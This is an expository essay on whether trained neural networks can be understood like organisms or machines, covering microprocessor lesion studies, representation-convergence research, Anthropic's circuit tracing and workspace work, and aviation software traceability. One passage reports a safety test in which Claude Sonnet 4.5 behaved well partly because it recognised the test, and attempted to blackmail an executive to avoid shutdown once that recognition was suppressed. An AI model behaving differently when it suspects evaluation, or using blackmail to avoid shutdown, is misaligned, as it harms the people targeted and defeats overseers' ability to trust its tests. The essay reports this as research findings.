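People also experiment on products whose plans they don't have. Engineers call this reverse engineering, and it involves as much discovery as a dissection does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 did this with a 1970s computer chip. The team removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the chip through a microscope in 72 overlapping pictures, and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors. A further 1,018 didn't show up in the pictures, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

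Conversely, people sometimes know how a grown thing works because they designed the relevant part. In 2000 the biologists Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put three genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, arranged in a ring so that each one switched off the next. They had calculated that such a ring could make the cells glow and fade in a regular rhythm, and it did. The bacteria grew and divided like any others. Elowitz and Leibler had to observe the cells to learn that only about 40% visibly kept the rhythm, but they already knew why those cells glowed.

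So being grown is neither necessary nor sufficient for having unknown workings. The "rather than" in the conclusion is also a mistake, because scientists who study grown things often borrow from engineering. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr proposed explaining the brain at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and which physical parts carry out the procedure. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, points out that Marr introduced these levels with a cash register before applying them to the brain. She also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that the levels match the steps an engineer takes in designing a machine. She thinks the comparison is useful because it lets scientists describe a very complicated organ in terms that make sense to people who design things, but that they can forget that a brain may not be as neatly layered as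 a machine.

Marr's scheme fits at least one trained network well. The network described earlier, which adds modulo 113, has a task (addition), a procedure (adding angles on circles) and a physical level (the weights and the computer that runs them).

### What origin can still tell a researcher

A defender of the argument could reply that origin affects which guesses are worth testing. Dennett defines reverse engineering as interpreting an artifact by working out the design considerations that must have governed it. Someone taking apart a cash register can reasonably assume that each wheel has a purpose and that the designer avoided parts that interfere with one another. That assumption would have misled anyone studying the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip, where cells with no wire to the output still affected how the circuit worked.

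Knowing that training produced a network is a reason to distrust guesses based on what a sensible engineer would have done, and to consider odder possibilities, such as three paths that add the same two numbers in parallel. This helps researchers choose hypotheses, but it doesn't tell them whether to prefer the methods of science to those of engineering.

*Machine Behaviour*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, makes the best-known case for studying machines as biologists study animals. It borrows four questions from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. The questions also suit an image network, described by Bornstein, that Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech tested with a kind of eye-tracking. The network could look at only a small patch of a photograph at a time. When the researchers asked whether a window had drapes, it looked first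 at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed there.

| Tinbergen's question | A songbird's song | The network that looks for a bed |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the behaviour off? | Longer days change the bird's hormones | A bed at the bottom of the picture |
| How did it develop in the individual? | The young bird copied adults | In its training photographs, windows with drapes seem to have been mostly in bedrooms |
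| What is it good for? | Attracting mates and defending territory | Answering correctly often enough for people to keep using the network |
| How did it evolve? | Ancestors sang in related ways | Its designers took over ideas from earlier image networks |

The answers in the right-hand column are useful, and reading the code that runs the network wouldn't have given the first one. But *Machine Behaviour* also covers trading and pricing algorithms, some of which people write by hand rather than train, because it is hard to work out in advance how they will interact with markets and with one another. It recommends observing machines because nobody can predict their behaviour well enough from their code, and that reason doesn't depend on training. Some of Tinbergen's questions are also easier to answer by other means when the subject is a machine. A biologist has to reconstruct a bird's ancestry,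 while someone studying a network can often read the records of earlier versions or ask the people who made them.

### The argument that survives

A more modest argument avoids these problems:

1. Nobody knows how most internal parts of a large trained network work, and no document explains them.
2. When nobody knows how something works and no document explains it, people have to find out by observation and experiment.
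3. So researchers who want to know how those parts work have to observe and experiment.

This argument depends on what people know. It would apply equally to an old banking program that nobody understands any more, and it stops applying to a network, or part of one, once somebody has explained it. Until then, engineers can still test the network against requirements.

What counts as unknown depends on the question. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), the neuroscientist Jessica Thompson discusses the complaint that using a neural network as a model of the brain replaces one black box with another. She replies that researchers can read a network's weights and activations, so it is opaque only relative to a further question. For example, a network trained to classify sounds might predict a listener's brain activity better than any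 hand-made model. Nobody knows beforehand what the network's learned features represent, but somebody who only wants to predict the brain activity may not need to know.

"Grown" is therefore a useful hint that experiments are needed, since training is why a network's developers can't explain how it works the way a kettle's designers can explain a kettle. But the experiments are necessary because that explanation is missing, not because the network was grown.

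### A processor studied as if it were an animal

Even if trained networks have to be studied by experiment, the available experiments may not work. Jonas and Kording tested several standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that people already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. Using Visual6502's wiring diagram, they simulated every transistor while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and they treated the three games as three behaviours of one animal. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, a far more complete record than any recording of a brain.

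Computing students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers. It does arithmetic in a unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description.

| Method | What they did | What it found | What it missed |
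|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Sorted transistors by their connections | Groups, such as transistors that store data and ones that control the registers | How the chip computes. Physically, there is only one type of transistor |
| Lesions | Disabled each transistor in turn | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They do simple jobs that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Tuning curves | Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
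| Correlations | Compared switching across 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across the group, much as in brains | The very simple interactions that produce the patterns |
| Regional averages | Averaged the switching in each area | Rhythms that differ by region and resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Granger causality | Tested whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another | Some true influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
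| Dimensionality reduction | Summarised all 3,510 transistors with six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes what it reads |

The lesion experiment is the easiest to misread. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors, presumably through a slip.) The transistors that stopped just one game belong to circuits such as adders, and the list would probably change with a different set of games. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might still conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

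None of the seven methods recovered the chip's organisation. Jonas and Kording suggest it might have helped to make the chip repeat a single operation, so that damage affected one thing at a time. They also suggest they could have looked for adders, if a theory had predicted them, or compared several processors.

### What the experiment implies for networks

The designers of the 6502 chose its parts and knew what they were for, so being grown can't explain why the methods failed on it. They failed even with complete data, so complete access to a network's weights may not be enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording add that if people find it so hard to understand artificial networks that they built and can fully inspect, a brain that learns by anything like gradient descent may also be very hard to understand.

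The *Donkey Kong* transistors also strengthen the earlier warning about ablation. A part that a model seems to need only for sums may do something more general that the other tests didn't require. Nanda and colleagues' adding network avoids this problem because it does only one thing, as Jonas and Kording recommend.

Researchers could also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. They could start with a network that adds numbers using weights someone calculated by hand. If a method couldn't find the angles in that network, researchers would have little reason to trust it on a chatbot.

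Some of the differences between the chip and a network favour the network researcher, though. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* were in the game's memory, not in the processor, which ran them with the same adders it used for everything else. A language model's weights hold both the general machinery and what the model learned about particular subjects in training. So a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is unsurprising in a language model, but there was no reason to expect a *Donkey Kong* transistor in the chip. Network researchers can also choose any input, whereas Jonas and Kording only watched games start up. And a large network can usually lose a single unit without much harm, while 44% of the chip's transistors were each essential to all three games.

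Networks are also harder to study than the chip. People designed the chip in neat layers, so there was a simple description for the methods to find. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* observes that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain. Nobody knows this about large networks either. When a method fails on a network, researchers often can't tell whether the method is poor or the network has no tidy organisation to find.

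### Whether there is a kind of thing to study

Natural scientists usually study a specimen to learn about others like it. Someone who measures the melting point of one piece of copper expects every other piece to melt at the same temperature. Philosophers call a class like copper a natural kind. Its members share many properties for a common reason, so discoveries about some of them support predictions about the rest. Frogs vary more than copper, but common ancestry and similar development give them the same organs, so a student who dissects one learns about others. The contents of a kitchen drawer don't form a natural kind, so nobody expects a general science of them.

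Whether there can be general laws about the insides of networks depends on whether separate training runs produce the same internal parts. If they do, a discovery about one model is evidence about others. Otherwise, it mainly describes that one model.

Newell and Simon wrote that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to learn why it fails, because researchers can open it up and see. What they find in one copy holds for all the others, since every copy runs the same code that a programmer wrote. But when developers retrain a network from a different random start, they may get a different mechanism, as happened with the clock and pizza networks, so examining one network isn't enough to learn how the others work.

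*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case that different networks develop similar internal representations. It argues that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the things outside. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the scene.

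"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each network turns its input into a list of activations, and inputs with similar lists count as neighbours. Suppose two of the vision network's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse have captions that are among the language network's ten nearest neighbours for the lighthouse caption. The score for that item is then 2/10 = 0.2, and the overall score is the average over all items. Language models that predicted text more accurately agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks were more alike.

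Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations are good enough as the number of tasks grows, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. If they are right, networks have something like a shared cause, as the members of a natural kind should.

But the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is far above chance, since with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01. Still, the networks disagree about more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also expect less convergence among networks built for one narrow task, and between networks trained on kinds of data that carry different information, since no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech."

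### Later tests of convergence

In 2025, Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues qualified the claim, finding that whether networks for different kinds of data become more alike depends on how much information those data share. In 2026, several groups examined the measurements of how alike networks are.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures, including the popular CKA, give higher scores to networks with more units per layer even if the activations are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a close match is more likely to occur by chance.

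To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the best match many times, and noted the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

or zero if that is negative. An observed 0.40 with a shuffled 0.30, for example, becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With CKA, which compares the arrangement of all the items at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are or on the arrangement as a whole.

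In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items (1,023 links), then counted how many links two networks shared. On the same 204 pairs, this agreement also generally rose with model size and closely followed the nearest-neighbour scores.

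Then they gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. At one setting, a 10% difference in length cut a link's credit to about 39%. Average scores fell to 39% of their earlier level for neighbours and 35% for the global links. Some drop was inevitable, but larger models' tendency to agree more also faded as the requirement became stricter. So networks seem to agree on which items are linked, even on a large scale, but much less on exact distances.

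Measured agreement also depends on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions and found that agreement between image and text networks dropped when the number of neighbours stayed small. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a spaniel picture may be any other dog, whereas millions of items require the networks to agree on much finer distinctions. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, and it was stable in both cases between networks for the same kind of data. The paper also found that the rise in agreement levels off in more recent language models.

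Part of the similarity between networks may come from the people who make them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reported a CKA similarity score of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights, so training had made them less alike by this measure. Raw CKA scores are hard to interpret, given Gröger and colleagues' work, but the result suggests that some of the similarity comes from the architecture, which people chose. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers favour certain designs and that the available hardware suits some designs better. If networks resemble one another mainly because companies copy the transformer and train it on much the same web pages, they form a kind in the way cars of one period do, and that kind could disappear when companies change their designs or training data.

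### Which general laws the evidence allows

Almost all of these tests measure how networks arrange their inputs, not which circuits carry out the steps of a computation. Two networks can arrange inputs alike while using different circuits, as the clock and pizza networks do. So even if one Claude model and another company's model placed exactly the same inputs near each other, researchers would still have to check whether the second model has the circuit for roughly estimating sums found in the first.

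The scores also don't establish what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose something in a person's head becomes active both when they see a cow and when they see a horse on a dark night. It might represent cows and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "cow or horse on a dark night". Correlations fit both descriptions, so even close agreement between two networks wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks become alike but finds no good reason to call the endpoint a model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the endpoint is.

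A general science of networks needs regularities that hold from one network to the next, but they don't have to reflect a Platonic reality. There is evidence that capable networks tend to group inputs in similar ways, particularly when they learn from the same kind of data. There is much less evidence for laws about particular circuits.

Training could also follow general laws even if the networks it produces differ. Biologists have a general theory of natural selection, though a squid and an oak have very little anatomy in common. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science whom Bornstein interviewed, suspected that any understanding of networks would resemble Darwin's *Origin of Species* more than Newton's *Principia*. Researchers would then explain networks case by case, using what they know about the process that produced them.

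Even without general laws, knowledge of a single network is valuable to a company with one model and millions of users, because every copy has the same weights. Their absence would cause the most trouble when the company trained a successor, since its researchers would have to check each earlier finding again.

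## What studying networks like organisms has found

Most of what researchers know about the insides of large language models comes from studying one model at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gets from a prompt to an answer. They compare their position to a biologist's because training, like evolution, seems to produce intricate mechanisms from simple principles.

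### From units to features

A single unit is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is spread over many of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore build a substitute for part of the model out of pieces that are easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

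1. They train a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary units. A penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment. Claude 3.5 Haiku's substitute has 30 million features.
2. They label a feature by reading the texts in which it becomes active.
3. They run the substitute on one prompt and add a correction wherever it departs from the original model, so that the two give exactly the same output. Nobody can interpret these corrections.
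4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the later ones.
5. They delete the features and links that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

The strength of a link is the earlier feature's activation times the weight of the connection. Suppose a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has an activation of 4 and connects to a "rabbit" feature with a weight of 0.5. The strength of that link is 2. If the only other input contributes −0.5, the "rabbit" feature receives a total of 1.5 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

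The team calls the resulting wiring diagram for one answer to one prompt an attribution graph. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress the graph's features in Claude and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### A planned rhyme

Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Its most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a diagram of the model's computation, they traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for the rhyming sound were already activating features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line had begun. They had expected the rhyme to emerge only at the last word, because training rewards a model for predicting the next token.

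When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Changing the planned words at any other token had no effect on the rhyme. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

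This is good evidence that activity at the line break can determine a word several tokens later, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Some interventions were also unnaturally strong. In another case, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation to make Claude give synonyms instead of opposites.

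### Addition in a bibliography

The same method produced the account of addition described earlier. For 36 + 59, the path that works out the last digit uses a feature that combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. The researchers also found this feature active in texts that contained no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

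The feature therefore has a causal role in both sums and dates, though nobody knows which of them training originally strengthened it for.

### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

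One reason is that the substitute is inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model, and the substitute's most probable next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. The diagrams predicted the effects of disabling features fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect. But when the team made the same change in the substitute and the original, the two diverged further with each layer.

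The corrections can also hide what led to a model's response. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the diagram at the scrambled words was uninterpretable correction, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier tokens to use, a step known as attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The diagram traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why that word mattered. In simpler models, it matters because it followed "Aunt" the last time.

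Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and say that a microscope should be judged by the discoveries it makes possible. That is a fair defence of the rhyme study, because one clear case refutes the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction can't prepare later words. But existence proofs are a poor basis for certifying a model as safe. The team accepts this, and says that if present methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that it isn't dangerous. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* has since applied the approach outside Anthropic.

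### A workspace inside Claude

In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that many specialised processes work separately in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. This would explain why you can describe and change a plan to go shopping, while your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, to use the examples in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether anything in Claude does the job of this workspace.

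They began by looking for activations that tend to make the model say a particular word, now or later. They took 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change to the activations at a given layer would change those at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Then they averaged the results:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word is

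word scores = U × J × activations

U is the model's own table of weights for turning its final activations into scores for words. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens because J is a Jacobian.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6.

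They repeated this on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the concept to reach the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" component already contained some of the answer, 8.

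The researchers also identified the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each pattern into a part that the lens could express as words and a remainder. The word-like part typically made up 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the word-like part from changing in response. This result is more informative than the lens's success in predicting what Claude will say, because that success follows largely from how the researchers defined the lens.

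### What Claude can do without the workspace

If this small part of the activations works like a workspace, some tasks should depend on it and others should not. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, swapped the name of the language inside the model, and set different tasks. These are the results for a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
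|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

Claude evidently has information about the language in more than one form, and only some tasks use the word-like form. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, a condition in which people with damaged vision can guess where an object is without being aware of seeing it.

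In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word-like components at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the treatment, and its translation fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. This test is weaker evidence than the Spanish experiment, which kept the passage the same and changed only what Claude had to do with it. In the broader test, the tasks that were barely affected may have been easier.

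The lens also helped show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in one safety test depended partly on recognising the test. The model faced a fictional situation in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the components corresponding to these words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

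### How far the comparison with the brain goes

A workspace is supposed to make the same information available to many processes. The researchers tested this by swapping one country for another, or one animal for another, in prompts that asked different things about the item. The right answer for the new item came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may fail to read them.

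The lens has other limitations. It can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, and no one can make sense of some of the lists. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which could reflect how Claude works or a failure of the method. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet explain how information enters the workspace or predict which new tasks will need it.

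Claude's architecture also differs from a brain's. In the theory, signals loop between brain regions to keep information in the workspace, while Claude's activations pass through the layers once for each token. The researchers also found no clearly separate specialised processors. They therefore claim that the workspace is similar in function but only partly similar in structure.

Anthropic invited outside comments, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the work was still underway, and that it changed partly in response to their queries. The experiments don't settle whether Claude experiences anything, and Gurnee's team takes no position on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small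 example on an open model, likewise concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Watching the parts form

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed a transformer with only 3 million weights through 50,000 training steps. The model had 16 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another.

For each head, the researchers estimated how the prediction of a given token changes when small changes to the head's weights make the model worse overall. If the prediction also tends to get worse, the head supports it, and if the prediction tends to improve, the head works against it. Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head. They then mapped the tokens so that those with similar numbers lie close together, much as biologists map cells by gene activity, and compared maps from different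 stages of training.

At step 900, the map hardly separated different kinds of tokens. By step 9,000, tokens that start words had moved away from tokens that end them. By step 17,500, the model had formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Researchers already knew about this circuit, so finding it served as a check on the method. The map also contained an unfamiliar cluster of spaces and line breaks, which the team calls the spacing fin and links to a mechanism for counting them.

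Three more networks, trained from different random starts and with their data in a different order, produced very similar maps. This is some evidence that internal parts develop in a regular way, though only for one tiny architecture and one source of data. The mapping technique can also distort large distances, and the way the researchers split text into tokens made spaces unusually prominent. Even at the end of training, about 95% of the variation lay along a single direction, roughly how far all the heads together support or oppose a token, and the specialisation that makes the maps striking was in the remaining 5%.

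*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares features across copies of larger models saved during training. Early features tended to detect particular tokens, while later ones detected grammatical groups, such as nouns made from verbs. This change continued after the models' accuracy had levelled off, so tests of accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

### Simple baselines and a change of aims

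If features are the natural parts of a network, they should be useful for detecting what it represents. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. They compared features from sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find persona-like parts, with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

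The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector limited to about 20 features did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. In December, it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it could measure progress.

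Features can also depend on the tool that finds them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting points, could share only about 30% of their features. A list of these features is therefore less like an anatomy than the word "biology" suggests.

Lindsey and colleagues had already argued that probes and similar tools work well once someone has a hypothesis, but that finding one is often harder. Nobody could have trained a probe for planned rhymes without first suspecting that they existed. The team admits that it didn't write down its expectations in advance or make a blind comparison, so its claim to have been surprised is subjective. The argument is still a good reason to use features for exploration, but it doesn't change DeepMind's finding that features were worse at detecting something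 people already knew to look for.

Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from this work. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the change of direction with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that researchers are still making progress toward understanding networks fully. An overview of circuit research on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, is closer to DeepMind's view. It describes the existing tools as imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions, and expresses hope that more researchers will use them to gain practical insights.

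### What comes from biology and what doesn't

These studies borrow several practices from biology, but networks allow researchers to carry them out in unusual ways.

| Practice | In biology | In a network | What only the network allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Recording which cells respond to a sight or sound | Finding which features a text activates | Recording every activation |
| Lesion | Damaging or silencing tissue | Suppressing features or attention heads | Undoing the damage completely and repeating the same input |
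| Development | Examining embryos at different ages | Examining copies saved during training | Returning one individual to any saved stage |
| Comparison | Comparing species or individuals | Comparing models, or runs with different random starts | Giving each network exactly the same training data |

Exact repetition makes it much easier to identify a cause. A medical trial needs a control group because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at once, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same text and change a single feature the second time. If everything else is the same, including any random choices, that change must have caused any difference in output. Researchers still need to test many texts, since an intervention that works on one prompt often fails on another.

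Because Anthropic's researchers can read every weight in a network, they can use backpropagation to calculate the effect of a small change. Both their wiring diagrams and the Jacobian lens depend on this calculation. It has no real counterpart in biology, where a neuroscientist has to stimulate a cell and measure what follows to learn how it affects the rest of the brain.

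## What engineering methods can do with a trained network

A company that wants to put a trained network in an aircraft has to show that the product is safe, even if nobody can explain how the network works. Engineers have a standard way to show this for other software, and some of its steps still work for a network.

### Following one requirement

Engineers start with requirements, which state what the product must do. They divide these among the product's components until each component is small enough for a programmer to write, and they record which code meets which requirement. They then test the code and submit the product to whoever has authority to accept it. If the product later fails, they look for the component responsible, repair it and repeat the tests.

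Suppose a landing aid must warn pilots whenever they are less than 20 seconds from a vehicle on the runway. If every airport vehicle transmits its position, ordinary software can do this. Engineers split the requirement into three smaller ones: calculate the distance to the vehicle, divide it by the aircraft's ground speed, and give a warning if the result is under 20 seconds. A programmer can write the code for each one without further information, which makes it a low-level requirement under DO-178C, a standard for airborne software.

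Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a trace is typically just a comment above a piece of code that gives the number of the requirement the code serves. Traces help engineers find code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody wants. They also help engineers find requirements that have no code, probably because somebody forgot to write it.

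Testing the landing aid is simple. At 70 metres per second, a vehicle 1,300 metres away is 18.6 seconds ahead and should set off the warning, while one 1,500 metres away is 21.4 seconds ahead and shouldn't. If warnings come late in a tailwind, an engineer can find the line of code that uses airspeed instead of ground speed, correct it, and rerun the tests for that requirement.

If some vehicles have no transmitter, the system has to find them in camera images. Engineers can still separate finding the vehicle from calculating the time, but they can't divide the finding any further. Nobody can write rules about pixels that pick out every fuel truck in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a sign. So engineers can no longer follow the usual sequence, and instead collect labelled images and train a network.

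| Step | Vehicles that transmit their position | Vehicles in a camera picture |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Warn when under 20 seconds away | The same |
| Division | Distance, speed and threshold | **Breaks:** nobody can divide "find the vehicle" into steps to program |
| Tracing | Each piece of code to a numbered requirement | No low-level requirements to trace the weights to |
| Verification | Tests of each piece and of the whole | Tests of the whole network on new pictures |
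| Acceptance | Every required test passes | Errors are rare enough |
| Repair | Correct the faulty line | Change the data or training, then test the whole network again |

Aravantinos and Diehl think the break in traceability comes from the task more than from the network, because engineers who could divide the task into programmable steps wouldn't need a network. That seems right for interpreting camera images, but training can also make a network hard to trace when the task is easy to program. Addition modulo 113 takes one line of code, yet nobody could trace the weights of the network that learned it to any step of the calculation until Nanda and colleagues worked out its method.

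### Tracing the data and the decisions instead

Since engineers can't trace the weights, Aravantinos and Diehl proposed tracing what produced them. The training data, architecture and training settings would replace the low-level requirements. Engineers would also divide the product's operating conditions into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts for a car, and assign each training picture to a part. A part with very few pictures might reveal a gap in the data, while one with very many is probably too broad to justify any particular picture.

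The same paper recommends tracing engineers' decisions. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so they would link each version to the previous one and include a measurement showing that it is better. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by handing over only the last version and claiming it was a lucky first attempt.

A computer safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and its authors printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the finished network will meet those requirements. The objection is serious because two networks trained with the same data and settings can behave differently, as the delivery van networks do. The proposed records would help an engineer investigate a failure, but only tests or an explanation of the weights could show that the network works.

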